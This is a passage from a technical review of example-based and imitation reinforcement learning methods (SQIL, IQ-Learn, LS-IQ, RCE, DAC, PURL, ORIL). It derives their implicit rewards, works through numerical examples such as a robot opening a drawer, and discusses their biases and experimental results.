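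The remaining tests used two simulated bodies, the humanoid and a running robot called HalfCheetah. Their actions are continuous, so Reddy and colleagues replaced soft Q-learning with soft actor-critic, a related method that trains a separate policy network. SQIL outperformed cloning and did about as well as GAIL. But the SQIL score came from its best run of ten consecutive training episodes, while the other scores came from an earlier publication, so small differences between them mean little.

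They also removed parts of SQIL one at a time on Lunar Lander. From the usual start every version succeeded in at least 82 percent of episodes. From the new start the differences were large:

- With λ = 0, so that the agent's own data had no influence, success fell from 0.89 to 0.12.
- With γ = 0, which removes all information about what follows an action, it was 0.41.
- With experience from random actions instead of the current policy, it was 0.47.
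- Regularised cloning, with its extra initial-state term, reached 0.66.

The first result is surprising because the full version used a λ of only 0.000001. Such a small weight may be enough because no other term in the loss covers states the expert never visited, so even a weak term can determine their values. The results for γ and for random actions support the explanation that value spreads backwards, since SQIL needs information about both where actions lead and what happens in the states its own policy reaches.

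### Which divergence does SQIL minimise?

Reddy and colleagues had no proof for SQIL like the one that ties GAIL to the Jensen-Shannon divergence. They state that they have not shown that SQIL, even with unlimited demonstrations, would match how often the expert visits each state. Two later papers come closer to an answer.

IQ-Learn also works with the reward that a Q-function implies, but doesn't fix that reward in advance. It searches for Q-values whose implied reward is high on the expert's transitions and low on the agent's, with a penalty on large rewards. If the penalty is the squared reward on the expert's data, the method minimises the χ² divergence between agent and expert. This divergence is the squared difference between how often the agent and the expert take a step, divided by the expert's frequency and summed over all steps. It can grow without limit if the agent does things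 the expert almost never does.

That result is about IQ-Learn. For SQIL, Garg and colleagues argue that training has no unique point to converge to, because the reward for a step depends on which half of the batch it came from. This could make training unstable near the end. The objection is weaker when the data are fixed, since the rewards then have a definite average, but SQIL's data change as the agent improves. Reddy and colleagues themselves advise stopping once the loss has settled.

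Garg and colleagues also report better results for their own method, IQ-Learn. On Atari games with 20 demonstrations, its normalised scores were three to seven times those of earlier methods such as SQIL. On simulated bodies with a single demonstration, they did not find SQIL competitive and left it out of the results. On Hopper, the correlation between recovered and true rewards was 0.99 for IQ-Learn, 0.90 for GAIL and 0.72 for SQIL.

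The closest match to SQIL comes from Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*. They noticed that IQ-Learn's code for continuous actions penalised rewards on the agent's data as well as the expert's, which its theory did not cover. With this change, they proved, the problem becomes reinforcement learning with two fixed rewards,

$$r_{\text{expert}}=\frac{1}{2\alpha c},\qquad r_{\text{agent}}=-\frac{1}{2(1-\alpha)c},$$

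where α is the expert's share of the penalty and $c$ is its strength. With α = 1/2 and $c$ = 1, the rewards are 1 and −1. The method then minimises the χ² divergence between the expert's behaviour and an equal mixture of the expert's and the agent's, with a term that favours varied actions. This divergence has an upper limit, because half of the mixture is always the expert's own behaviour. The best reward is bounded too. For a step three times as common for the expert as for the agent it is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1), or 0.5, which is also the average of the labels 1 and −1 in those proportions.

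This result does not strictly apply to the original SQIL. The agent's reward in the formula is always negative, so no α below 1 gives the reward of 0 that SQIL uses, and Al-Hafez and colleagues claim only "strong relations" between the two. The difference matters little if episodes never end. Changing the labels from 1 and 0 to 1 and −1 doubles every reward and subtracts 1, which leaves the ranking of policies the same as long as the bonus for varied actions also doubles. When episodes can end, subtracting 1 also makes ending them more attractive, as DAC's negative rewards do.

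The proof also assumes that the agent's half of the data comes from its current policy, but SQIL, like DAC, draws it from a buffer filled by all the agent's past policies. At most, SQIL approximately minimises this χ² divergence when the labels are 1 and −1 or an equivalent pair, the two halves have equal weight, and the buffer's data resembles what the current policy would produce.

Fixed rewards set the highest and lowest possible Q-values in advance, at 100 and −100 for rewards of 1 and −1 with γ = 0.99. SQIL doesn't take advantage of these limits, but LS-IQ clips its training targets to them. LS-IQ also trains the expert's Q-values directly towards the maximum, without bootstrapping. It gives absorbing states a value computed from the same two rewards, which removes the bias about ending episodes. On simulated walking and running tasks, LS-IQ matched or outperformed SQIL and the other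 methods compared. The fixed target for the expert helped significantly, but the LS-IQ paper justifies it only by intuition and acknowledges that it biases learning towards the expert's data.

### Changing SQIL for success examples

SQIL's update needs an action and a next state. A success example has neither, because it is a single state, such as a picture of an open drawer. When only the actions are missing, LS-IQ trains a second model to infer them from each pair of successive states, but a single state provides no such pair.

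Ablett and colleagues' substitutes, an action from the current policy and the example as its own next state, lead to the following training targets, where $s^*$ is a success example and $a'$ is an action from the current policy:

$$\text{example: } r^*+\gamma\,Q(s^*,a'),\qquad \text{agent's transition: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a').$$

They found that labels of 1 for examples and −1 for the agent's data worked better than 1 and 0. They multiply the labels by 0.1, so with γ = 0.99 the Q-values should lie between −10 and 10. A success example has a Q-value of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. The pull that opens the drawer has a Q-value of −0.1 + 0.99 × 10 = 9.8, and at 100 steps from success the Q-value is about −2.7. These figures ignore the negative labels given to open drawers once the agent starts opening the drawer itself.

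The improvement may arise because a new network's estimates usually start near 0. That is the lowest correct value when the labels are 1 and 0, but the middle of the range when they are 1 and −1. With labels of 1 and −1, training lowers the values of familiar failures below those of untried states, which may encourage the agent to explore.

Assuming that a success state leads to itself works for an open drawer, which stays open if nobody touches it. It would work poorly for a hammer in mid-swing, because the update would treat a momentary state as permanent and value it too highly. The agent's own transitions can correct this only after it has reached such a state and seen what follows.

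Taking actions from the current policy also has a drawback. If the policy tends to push the drawer shut again, the update gives that action the full value of success until data from the buffer correct it. IQ-Learn also uses the policy's actions when demonstrations lack them. With one demonstration on Hopper, it scored 2,507 this way, compared with 3,546 when it had the expert's actions, though ten demonstrations nearly closed the gap. The drop in performance is probably smaller with success examples, because a hopping robot needs the right action at every moment, while an agent at an open drawer mostly has to leave it alone.

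Ablett and colleagues also made other changes to the version of SQIL that beat DAC and RCE in their tests. They added random noise to the examples, scaled to how much each feature varies among them, so a feature that never varies gets no noise. This helped slightly, and more when there were fewer examples. In some of their simulated tasks, they also used n-step returns, which use the rewards from several steps before relying on the model's own estimate, and dropped the bonus for varied actions from the training target.

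## How does RCE predict success directly?

Unlike DAC and SQIL, RCE can learn from success examples without being adapted. Eysenbach and colleagues train a single network, a classifier C(s, a), to predict whether the agent will succeed later if it takes action a in state s. The policy learns to choose actions with a high C(s, a).

The agent's actions aren't labelled with their outcomes, but Eysenbach explains that two facts can replace the labels. A success example is a success by definition, and if the next state is likely to lead to success, so is the current one. The classifier's prediction for one step can therefore serve as the label for the step before it, which is why the method has "recursive" in its name.

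RCE grew out of C-learning, an earlier method by the same three researchers that trains a classifier to predict whether an agent will reach one particular state. They first tried adapting C-learning to use success examples, but on a puck-pushing task the adapted version had an average return of about 0.07, compared with 0.2 for RCE.

### A classifier whose odds are a probability

Let P(s, a) be the probability that the task is solved at a randomly chosen future moment after taking action a in state s. This is the example-based control objective measured from that state and action. For the drawer, P is the Q-value under the written reward, divided by 100, so it is 1 if the drawer is open and stays open.

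A classifier can estimate P by comparing two sets of state-action pairs. The first contains only pairs that led to success (the positives), and the second contains every pair in the agent's buffer, whether or not it led to success. Suppose a pair appears 100 times in the buffer and led to success 40 of those times. It appears 40 times in the first set and 100 times in the second, so the classifier's best output, C, is 40/140, or about 0.29. The odds, C/(1 − C), are 40/100, or 0.4, which is the pair's success rate.

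For this to work in general, the positives need a total weight equal to the overall probability of future success, written $p(e_{t+}=1)$, while the buffer has a weight of 1. Bayes' rule then gives

$$C(s,a)=\frac{P(s,a)}{P(s,a)+1},\qquad \frac{C(s,a)}{1-C(s,a)}=P(s,a).$$

An action that is certain to succeed has a C of only 1/2, because each of its appearances counts once in each set.

With these weights, training should maximise

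$$p(e_{t+}=1)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{positives}}[\log C(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{buffer}}[\log(1-C(s,a))].$$

The second average is easy to estimate by drawing pairs from the buffer, but the first is not, because the buffer doesn't record which pairs led to success.

### Replacing the missing positives

Eysenbach and colleagues remove the positives from the objective in three steps. They begin by rewriting the average over positives as a weighted average over the buffer, again by Bayes' rule:

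$$p(e_{t+}=1)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{positives}}[\log C(s,a)]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{buffer}}[P(s,a)\log C(s,a)].$$

The objective no longer needs samples of positives, but it now contains P, which is the unknown. The next step splits P into success now and success later:

$$P(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,p(e_t=1\mid s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[P(s',a')].$$

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the current policy takes there. The classifier can estimate the later part itself, from its odds at the next step:

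$$w=\frac{C(s',a')}{1-C(s',a')}.$$

That leaves success now, $p(e_t=1\mid s)$, which is where the success examples come in. If the user's states are distributed like the buffer's, Bayes' rule turns the remaining average over the buffer into an average over the examples:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{buffer}}[p(e_t=1\mid s)\log C(s,a)]=p_U(e_t=1)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{examples}}[\log C(s^*,a)].$$

Putting the pieces together, and leaving out the constant $p_U(e_t=1)$, gives the objective that RCE maximises:

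$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{examples}}[\log C(s^*,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{buffer}}\big[\gamma w\log C(s,a)+\log(1-C(s,a))\big].$$

The examples term raises C on solved states. The last term lowers C on everything in the buffer, and the term with w raises it again wherever the next step looks promising. The two buffer terms can be combined into one cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for training a classifier towards a label between 0 and 1. The training labels and weights are then:

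| | Target for C | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Success example | 1 | 1 − γ |
| Transition from the buffer | γw/(1 + γw) | 1 + γw |

The constant $p_U(e_t=1)$ is the share of the user's states in which the task was solved. The derivation in the paper's appendix includes it up to the last line, but the final loss drops it, which is the same as setting it to 1. If the true share is one in twenty, every odds value comes out 20 times too large. C always rises with the odds, so the rankings of actions and policies don't change.

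But the odds are then only proportional to a probability, so they can exceed 1. For a drawer that stays open, they converge to the density ratio ρ(s). If open drawers are 30 times as common among the examples as in the buffer, C approaches 30/31, or about 0.97. Under the original definition, C would be at most 1/2.

Two misprints could mislead anyone who implements RCE from the paper. The appendix puts γ in front of log(1 − C) as well. With that extra factor, γ would cancel out of the bootstrapped part, and distant success would count as much as immediate success. The printed algorithm also adds the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to the network's weights instead of subtracting it.

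### One update in numbers

For each update, RCE draws a batch of success examples and a batch of transitions from the buffer. As in the adapted SQIL, the current policy supplies the action missing from each example. The derivation strictly requires an action from the average of all the policies that filled the buffer, but Eysenbach and colleagues trained a network to imitate that average policy and found that the current policy worked at least as well.

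If γ = 0.9 and the classifier outputs 1/3 at the next step, the odds there are w = 0.5, so γw = 0.45. The target for the current step is 0.45/1.45, or about 0.31, with a weight of 1.45. That target corresponds to odds of 0.45, which is 0.9 times the odds at the next step.

If the classifier currently outputs 0.2 for this transition, the loss pushes the output up with a gradient of size 1.45 × (0.31 − 0.2), or 0.16, measured on the number the network produces before squashing it into the range 0 to 1. A success example with the same output has a target of 1 but a weight of only 0.1, so its gradient has size 0.08. At the usual γ of 0.99, a success example's weight is 0.01.

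The target for a transition is always below 1, which is the target for a success example. Ablett and colleagues call this a major benefit of RCE, because no update pulls the value of a state in the buffer above that of a success example. The limit applies to C, not to the odds, which can grow very large as C approaches 1.

Ablett and colleagues also describe a hybrid that shows how close RCE is to SQIL. It keeps the cross-entropy loss and the target of 1 for examples, but drops RCE's weights and uses γC(s′, a′) as the target for transitions. In the example above, the hybrid's target is 0.30 and RCE's is 0.31. The targets differ because RCE discounts the odds rather than the prediction itself. The gap is wider when the next prediction is high. If it is 0.9, the hybrid's target is 0.81 and RCE's is 0.89. In Ablett and colleagues' tests, SQIL with its usual squared error almost always did better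 than both.

Unlike the adapted SQIL, RCE doesn't need a next state for a success example, so it doesn't have to assume that a hammer in mid-swing stays there forever. It can still overvalue such a state until the agent has reached similar ones, because until then the data has no lower targets to offset the target of 1.

### The reward inside the loss

The same labels show what RCE is maximising. A given state-action pair has the label 1 with a weight of $(1-\gamma)p(e_t=1\mid s)$ from the examples, the label 1 with a weight of γw from the next step, and the label 0 with a weight of 1. The classifier's best output is the average label, and its odds are the weight of the 1s divided by the weight of the 0s:

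$$\frac{C(s,a)}{1-C(s,a)}=(1-\gamma)\,p(e_t=1\mid s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{C(s',a')}{1-C(s',a')}\right].$$

This is a Bellman equation, which defines a Q-value by relating the value at one step to the value at the next. Here the odds are the Q-value and the reward is $(1-\gamma)p(e_t=1\mid s)$, so RCE maximises this reward without having to compute it.

You can recover the reward from a trained classifier by taking its odds at one step and subtracting γ times its odds at the next. Reddy and colleagues derived SQIL by penalising the size of rewards recovered this way. Eysenbach and colleagues tried something similar with RCE, pushing the recovered reward towards 0 or into the range from 0 to 1, and saw no benefit.

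### What the proofs cover

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that RCE's predictions converge to the correct odds for a given policy if the classifier is a table with a separate entry for every state and action. They show that the expected updates are then the same as those of value iteration, a standard procedure that converges.

The other result is that, if the classifier is exact, a new policy that always takes the action with the highest C is at least as likely to solve the task as the old policy. Taking the highest-rated action once and then returning to the old policy can't lower the agent's chance of success, because C already predicts what follows under the old policy. The same reasoning applies to each later step.

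Both results need conditions that don't hold in practice. A robot's positions are continuous, so RCE uses a neural network, and changing its prediction for one state changes its predictions for others. The improvement result needs exact predictions, since a small error can rank the wrong action highest. The analysis also assumes a fixed set of transitions, but the agent in the experiments keeps adding new ones. The whole analysis depends on the user's states being distributed like the buffer's.

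Adding transitions to the buffer changes the reward, because ρ(s) falls for open drawers as the agent learns to open them. The convergence proof therefore applies to each snapshot of the buffer, but not to the whole course of training.

### A worst-case version

Eysenbach and colleagues also propose robust example-based control, a version of the problem that does without the condition on the user's states. The policy has to do as well as possible under the least favourable assumption about the user:

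$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{p_U(s)}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\left[\frac{p_U(s\mid e=1)}{p_U(s)}\,p(e=1)\right].$$

One can picture an opponent who chooses $p_U(s)$, the user's distribution over states, after seeing the policy. The opponent's best choice makes each state's probability proportional to

$$\sqrt{d_\pi(s)\,p_U(s\mid e=1)},$$

where $d_\pi(s)$ is how much of its time the policy spends in state s, with later steps counting for less. A success state then counts for less the more often the policy visits it. Apart from a constant factor, the policy's worst-case score is

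$$\left(\sum_s\sqrt{d_\pi(s)\,p_U(s\mid e=1)}\right)^2=\left(1-\tfrac12H^2\right)^2.$$

Here H² is the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are:

$$H^2=\sum_s\left(\sqrt{d_\pi(s)}-\sqrt{p_U(s\mid e=1)}\right)^2.$$

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when they don't overlap. The best robust policy is therefore the one whose states are distributed most like the examples. (The paper's statement of the result leaves out the square and the constant, which make no difference to which policy is best.)

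Suppose half of the drawer examples show the gripper closed around the handle and half show it hooked over the drawer's edge. If we ignore the time before the drawer opens, a policy that always uses the handle scores 0.5, one that uses the handle 90 percent of the time scores 0.8, and one that uses both grips equally scores 1.

The robust policy would still work some of the time if half the examples later turned out to be mislabelled. For many tasks, though, the person doesn't want this. Someone who wants a drawer open usually doesn't care which grip the robot uses, but the robust objective penalises a robot that settles on the easier one. The robust objective also makes the problem more like the distribution matching in DAC and GAIL.

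Eysenbach and colleagues argue that when the agent keeps collecting data, ordinary RCE already behaves somewhat as if it were optimizing the robust objective, though they don't train on that objective directly. In a simple two-dimensional navigation task, they placed two groups of success examples at different distances from the start. With a fixed set of transitions spread evenly over the space, RCE's agent went straight to the nearer group. When the agent periodically collected new transitions with its current policy, the final policy visited both groups. According to them, a frequently visited success state becomes common in the buffer, so the classifier's prediction for it falls and the other group becomes more attractive.

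They also prove that the best robust policy can be a fixed point of this loop, meaning that training RCE on that policy's own data could return the same policy. They call the result "quite weak". It requires the policy's states to match the examples exactly, so the agent would have to spend every step in a success state, and an agent that starts in front of a closed drawer can't do that. The proof also doesn't show that the loop ever reaches the fixed point. Even at the fixed point, every state is equally good and every policy counts as optimal, so RCE could return a different policy.

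### From the loss to a working agent

Eysenbach and colleagues built RCE by changing a few lines of an existing soft actor-critic program. The most important addition to the loss was a training target that looks ten steps ahead. RCE averages the ordinary target with one based on the odds ten steps later:

$$y=\frac12\left(\frac{\gamma w_{1}}{1+\gamma w_{1}}+\frac{\gamma^{10}w_{10}}{1+\gamma^{10}w_{10}}\right),$$

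where $w_1$ and $w_{10}$ are the odds one and ten steps ahead. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the odds are 0.1 at the next step but 0.6 ten steps later, because the gripper has reached the handle by then. The one-step target is 0.09 and the ten-step target is 0.35, so the average is 0.22. News of the handle therefore travels back much faster than one step at a time.

Looking ten steps ahead is faster but less accurate. The ten recorded actions may come from an old policy, while C should predict the results of the current one. The formula also leaves out any success in the steps between. If the drawer is open throughout, P should be 1, but counting only the present step and everything from the tenth step on gives 0.01 + 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.91. Eysenbach and colleagues still found that looking further ahead clearly improved performance.

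*Contrastive Example-Based Control* (Hatch, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a later method that learns an implicit model of how states lead to one another over many steps and uses it to represent the Q-values. It is for offline learning, where the agent has a fixed set of transitions and can't collect more. It outperformed methods that first learn a reward, both on tasks with images and on tasks with measured positions.

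RCE removes soft actor-critic's bonus for varied actions when training the classifier but keeps it when training the policy, with a fixed weight of 0.0001. The weight has to be small because C only ranges from 0 to 1. The dropped constant $p_U(e_t=1)$ can still matter here because it scales the odds. Two actions with odds of 1 and 0.99 differ in C by 0.0025. If both odds are 30 times larger, C differs by only 0.0003, so the same bonus has about eight times as much influence on the choice between them.

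Soft actor-critic trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to guard against overestimation. When the robot had to move an object from one bin to another, the predictions were too low, so Eysenbach and colleagues used the higher estimate for that task, which substantially improved the results. The bin-picking result therefore depends on a setting they changed after seeing the method perform poorly. They kept the other settings the same for every task.

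RCE was less sensitive to most other settings. Performance was about the same for any γ between 0.95 and 0.998, and worse at 0.9 and 0.999. Input noise, a gradient penalty and weight decay generally helped only slightly, so the final version uses none of these protections against memorising the examples. Rescaling w to lie between 0 and 1 substantially hurt performance, probably because subtracting the lowest value and dividing by the range breaks the relation between one step's odds and the next step's.

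When RCE learned from images, Eysenbach and colleagues left the network that processes them untrained, with random weights. This worked at least as well as training it and was much faster, and they did the same for the methods they compared with RCE. But all the methods, including RCE, failed on image versions of the harder manipulation tasks. Eysenbach and colleagues suspect the cause is the general difficulty of learning Q-values from images by bootstrapping.

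### Poorly calibrated predictions

A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often events occur, so that events it gives a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. Eysenbach and colleagues report that RCE's predictions were not well calibrated but still produced an effective policy. They compare this to the inaccurate Q-values that other researchers have found in ordinary reinforcement learning.

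RCE's predictions are probably not well calibrated. Dropping the constant multiplies the odds by an unknown factor, even with perfect training. The ten-step target adds a bias, and errors in one prediction carry over to those trained on it. The policy can still work despite these errors because it depends only on which action is better in the current state. For example, tripling every odds value doesn't change which action has the highest odds.

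The numbers are much less useful to a person. An output of 0.3 has odds of 0.43, but that doesn't mean the robot has a 43 percent chance of having the drawer open at a random future moment. A higher average output also doesn't show that one trained policy is better than another, since the unknown factor may differ between them. To find out how often a policy succeeds, somebody has to run it and check the drawer. Eysenbach and colleagues leave to future work the problem of finding better ways to judge a policy from recorded data.

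## What do the three methods assume about the examples and the agent's own data?

DAC, SQIL and RCE all learn by comparing the success examples with the agent buffer. If training were perfect, the reward each method gives a state would depend only on ρ(s), the density ratio between the examples and the buffer. The methods therefore share two weaknesses, because this ratio changes with the habits of whoever supplied the examples and falls when the agent succeeds.

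### Three functions of one ratio

Suppose each batch contains equal numbers of states from the examples and the buffer. A perfect discriminator then outputs D = ρ/(1+ρ). DAC's reward log D − log(1−D) becomes log ρ, and the alternative −log(1−D) becomes log(1+ρ). SQIL's average label, with λ = 1, is ρ/(1+ρ). RCE's implicit reward is (1−γ) times the probability that the state solves the task, which is (1−γ)ρ without the constant that RCE drops:

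$$\text{DAC: }\log\rho\ \text{ or }\ \log(1+\rho),\qquad \text{SQIL: }\frac{\rho}{1+\rho},\qquad \text{RCE: }(1-\gamma)\rho.$$

These expressions follow from the methods' formulas, though none of the three original papers presents them together. All of them increase with ρ, so the three methods rank states in the same order. The size of the reward gap between two states differs by method, and this can change the best policy, because that policy depends on how a large, distant reward compares with a small, nearby one.

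The table gives the rewards for an open drawer when every example shows that state and γ = 0.9. The last row is a limiting case because every episode starts with the drawer closed.

| Open drawers in the buffer | ρ | DAC, log ρ | DAC, log(1+ρ) | SQIL | RCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 2.30 | 2.40 | 0.91 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.1 |

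The drawer is equally open in every row, but the reward for an open drawer falls as the agent gets better at opening it, by 90 percent under RCE and 45 percent under SQIL. This does little harm as long as the agent has no other source of reward, because a closed drawer has a ρ of 0 and gets no reward under either method.

It matters more when some other state also has a high ρ. Suppose 5 percent of the examples are bad because the camera misread the marker on a closed drawer and recorded the drawer as open. This lookalike makes up only 0.1 percent of the buffer, so its ρ is 50. Real open drawers make up 95 percent of the examples and 47.5 percent of the buffer, so their ρ is 2. The lookalike earns 5.6 times as much as the real goal under DAC's log ρ, 1.5 times as much under SQIL and 25 times as much under RCE. If the agent could stay in either state forever and earned nothing on the way,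 it would be worth taking up to 30 extra steps to reach the lookalike instead of the real goal under RCE, but only three under SQIL.

The advantage shrinks once the agent visits the lookalike, because those visits enter the buffer. But with 100,000 transitions stored, the agent would need about 2,500 more visits to bring the lookalike's ρ down to 2.

### Where the formulas stop being exact

SQIL's average label is ρ/(ρ+λ), where λ is the weight on the agent's data. A state ten times rarer among the examples than in the buffer (ρ = 0.1) has an average label of 0.09 when λ = 1, but 0.91 when λ = 0.01, one of the values Reddy and colleagues used. With a small λ, SQIL hardly distinguishes between states that resemble the examples a little and states that resemble them a lot.

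Actions also affect the comparison, because SQIL and RCE score state-action pairs and use the current policy to supply the action for each success example. The ratio is therefore ρ(s) multiplied by how often the current policy takes the action in that state, divided by how often the buffer's past policies took it. If the current policy holds the handle still in 80 percent of open-drawer states and past policies did so in 20 percent, that action has a ratio of 4ρ(s). Both methods thus give extra credit to actions that the current policy takes at the goal more often than past policies did. A discriminator that takes only states as input doesn't have this bias.

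The adapted SQIL also changes what the agent learns about the world, because it treats each example as its own next state. If an open-drawer state has a ρ of 10, then for every real transition from that state, the agent trains on ten made from examples, in which the drawer stays open. In RCE, the examples affect only the reward.

The largest departure comes from the neural networks. A robot almost never reaches exactly the same position twice, so ρ(s) depends on which states the network treats as alike. A network that separates states too finely memorises the examples and gives every state the agent reaches a ρ near 0, while one that groups them too coarsely gives a half-open drawer the same ρ as an open one.

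Errors in bootstrapping can also distort the ranking. Ablett and colleagues recorded Q-values from partly trained SQIL agents that practised several tasks at once. Some unfamiliar states, such as gripping two blocks together, had higher Q-values than the success examples, although the labels made success the best possible outcome. The formulas for ρ therefore describe the methods' targets, which a trained network may not match closely.

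### How often did the person try each way?

Even with perfect networks, ρ(s) matches the probability of success only if the person visited each state as often as the agent did. In an example from Eysenbach and colleagues, a person tidying a room usually puts things on a shelf at eye level, while a robot deals more often with the shelf near the floor. The robot would then rate high shelves as more satisfactory, although they may be much harder for it to reach.

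Suppose both shelves are equally acceptable, and 80 percent of the examples show the high one and 20 percent the low one. In the robot's buffer, objects are on the high shelf in 2 percent of states and on the low shelf in 10 percent, so ρ is 40 for the high shelf and 2 for the low one. RCE's reward is 20 times as high for the high shelf, so the robot should aim for it even if it succeeds there only a tenth as often as on the low one. SQIL's reward is about 1.5 times as high for the high shelf, so the robot should choose it only if it succeeds there at least two-thirds as often. More examples wouldn't help, because they would still be split 80 to 20.

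Other methods have the same problem. Eysenbach and colleagues show that the classifier in VICE, a forerunner that also learns from desired outcomes, needs the same assumption about the person's states, and say earlier work made it without stating it. They also discuss DisCo RL, which ignores the buffer and rewards states according to how common they are among the examples. That would be correct only if the person had visited every state equally often. In the cleaning task, DisCo RL would also favour the high shelf, only because the person did.

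The agent's data can partly correct the bias. The formulas fit the navigation test, in which RCE's agent visited the farther group of success examples only when it kept collecting data. Suppose each group supplies half of the examples, and the nearer one fills 40 percent of the buffer while the farther one fills 1 percent. Dividing each group's share of the examples by its share of the buffer gives 1.25 for the nearer group and 50 for the farther one, so RCE rewards the farther group 40 times as much. SQIL would reward it only about 1.8 times as much and should therefore switch to it less readily, but the test covered only RCE.

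ρ evens out only when the agent's successes are divided in the same proportions as the examples, so this correction doesn't lead the agent to the easiest form of success. In the cleaning task, it pulls the agent towards placing four objects on the high shelf for every one on the low shelf. The agent therefore picks up the person's habits, whether or not the person meant them as part of the goal.

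### When success counts as failure

All three methods label the agent's own transitions 0, including the ones in which it opens the drawer. These labels are nearly always right early in training but become less accurate as the policy improves.

SQIL's equal batches limit this effect, as Reddy and colleagues point out. Without them, 200 examples would soon be lost among the agent's own successes. If the buffer held 100,000 transitions with the drawer open, the average label for an open drawer would be 0.002. With equal batches, the effective reward for copying the expert stays at or above

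$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda},$$

which is 0.5 when λ = 1 and 0.99 when λ = 0.01. This is the general label ρ/(ρ+λ) at ρ = 1, the point at which the agent's data look just like the expert's.

The minimum average label of 0.5 holds for the behaviour as a whole but not for every state. If half the drawer examples show the gripper around the handle, and the agent uses that grip in 90 percent of the states in its buffer, ρ is 0.56. The average label for the handle grip is then 0.36, which is below 0.5. This can't happen with a single kind of success, because a state that makes up all the examples can't be more common in the buffer.

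*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) describes another problem with a learned discriminator. As the agent improves, the discriminator can keep distinguishing agent from expert by details unrelated to the task, such as the lighting in an image, instead of settling at 1/2. It then gives low rewards to the agent's successes because they aren't in the training examples.

Xu and Denil measured this on a simulated arm that had to lift a banana-shaped object. They kept some expert demonstrations out of training and checked how the discriminator classified them. As training continued, GAIL's discriminator still classified its training demonstrations as successes, but it did so for fewer and fewer of the held-out ones, because it had learned to identify particular recordings rather than the lifted object.

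### Treating the buffer as unlabelled

Their remedy, PURL, comes from positive-unlabelled learning, a family of methods for training a classifier from known positives and a mixture of unknown positives and negatives. Suppose a share η of the buffer consists of successes, and these successes are distributed like the examples. The loss from labelling the whole buffer 0 then has two parts, one from the hidden successes and one from the real failures. The examples can stand in for the hidden successes, so subtracting their part leaves an estimate for the failures alone. In the convention where D is near 1 for examples, the loss to minimise is

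$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{examples}}[-\log D]+\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{buffer}}[-\log(1-D)]-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{examples}}[-\log(1-D)]\Big).$$

The expression in the large brackets estimates a loss on failures, so it should never be negative. A flexible network can make it negative by memorising the examples, because the last term grows without limit as D approaches 1 on them. PURL therefore replaces the bracket with −β whenever it falls below −β, where β is zero or a small positive number. From then on, memorising brings no further gain from that part of the loss. (Xu and Denil's printed formula for the discriminator swaps the expert's and the agent's data inside the bracket, but their general formula has them the right way round.)

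With perfect training, the output is D = ηρ(s), capped at 1. This is Bayes' rule again, with η in place of the constant that RCE drops. If η matches the true share of successes, the decline in the first table disappears. The product ηρ is 0.1 × 10, then 0.5 × 2, then 1 × 1, so an open drawer always scores 1.

Xu and Denil note that η should rise as the policy improves, but they keep it fixed. With η = 0.5, an agent that always succeeds has a D of 0.5, the same as under an ordinary discriminator. Their version probably helps more by preventing memorisation than by correcting the labels late in training.

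The experiments compared PURL with GAIL on three simulated tasks, using 50 expert trajectories each for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking blocks. The discriminators received images, while the policies received positions. All the methods came close to the expert on walking. On lifting, GAIL without data augmentation (random changes to the images) learned nothing, while PURL beat GAIL with augmentation and nearly matched the expert. On stacking, GAIL's discriminator started to overfit after 10 million steps. PURL beat GAIL by a wide margin on this task but didn't reach the best possible performance.

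PURL's discriminator also continued to classify all the held-out demonstrations of lifting as successes. The share of the agent's own states that it classified as successes rose towards the setting η. A low η made the discriminator classify everything as a failure, and a high one made it classify everything as a success. The best value for lifting was 0.5, but Xu and Denil say that the best value depends on the task and the number of demonstrations.

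Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, applied the same loss to fixed data. Their method, ORIL, learns a reward from demonstrations and unlabelled episodes, uses it to label all the data, and trains a policy without further interaction. They started with 8,000 recorded episodes for each robot task, about a quarter of which were successful. Each successful episode had a one-in-sixteen chance of becoming a demonstration, so most of the successes stayed in the unlabelled set. This is a severe test for any method that labels unlabelled data 0, because it gives that label to most of the successes.

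The table shows the average return on two of the four tasks. Each episode had 400 steps, and each step in which the task was solved added 1 to the return. To discourage memorising, the ordinary classifier used data augmentation and trained on only half of the unlabelled episodes. ORIL used the same measures but with the positive-unlabelled loss.

| | Fixed labels of 1 and 0 | Ordinary classifier | ORIL | True reward |
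|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide | 58 | 173 | 214 | 312 |
| Stack banana | 208 | 232 | 257 | 300 |

Żołna and colleagues describe the fixed labels as equivalent to a completely overfitted reward model, because they assign 0 to every unlabelled success. The labels hurt performance far more on Slide than on Stack banana. On Slide, they did worse than simply copying the demonstrations, which scored 181. The test used SQIL's labels but not its whole method, since the policy couldn't collect data to correct its mistakes. Still, the result suggests that SQIL's labels are a poor choice for a fixed data set with many unlabelled successes.

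They also tried a constraint from an earlier method, TRAIL, which stops the classifier from distinguishing the first ten observations of a demonstration from the first ten of an unlabelled episode. With this constraint, the agent scored 224 on Slide but only 178 on Stack banana. The constraint can't be used directly in example-based control, because success examples contain no early observations.

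The positive-unlabelled loss still applies, but it relies on the same assumption about the person's habits. In the cleaning task, successes make up 12 percent of the buffer. With η = 0.12, D reaches its maximum of 1 for the high shelf but only 0.12 × 2, or 0.24, for the low shelf, which is just as acceptable. The subtraction works only if the examples resemble the agent's own successes, which they don't in this task.

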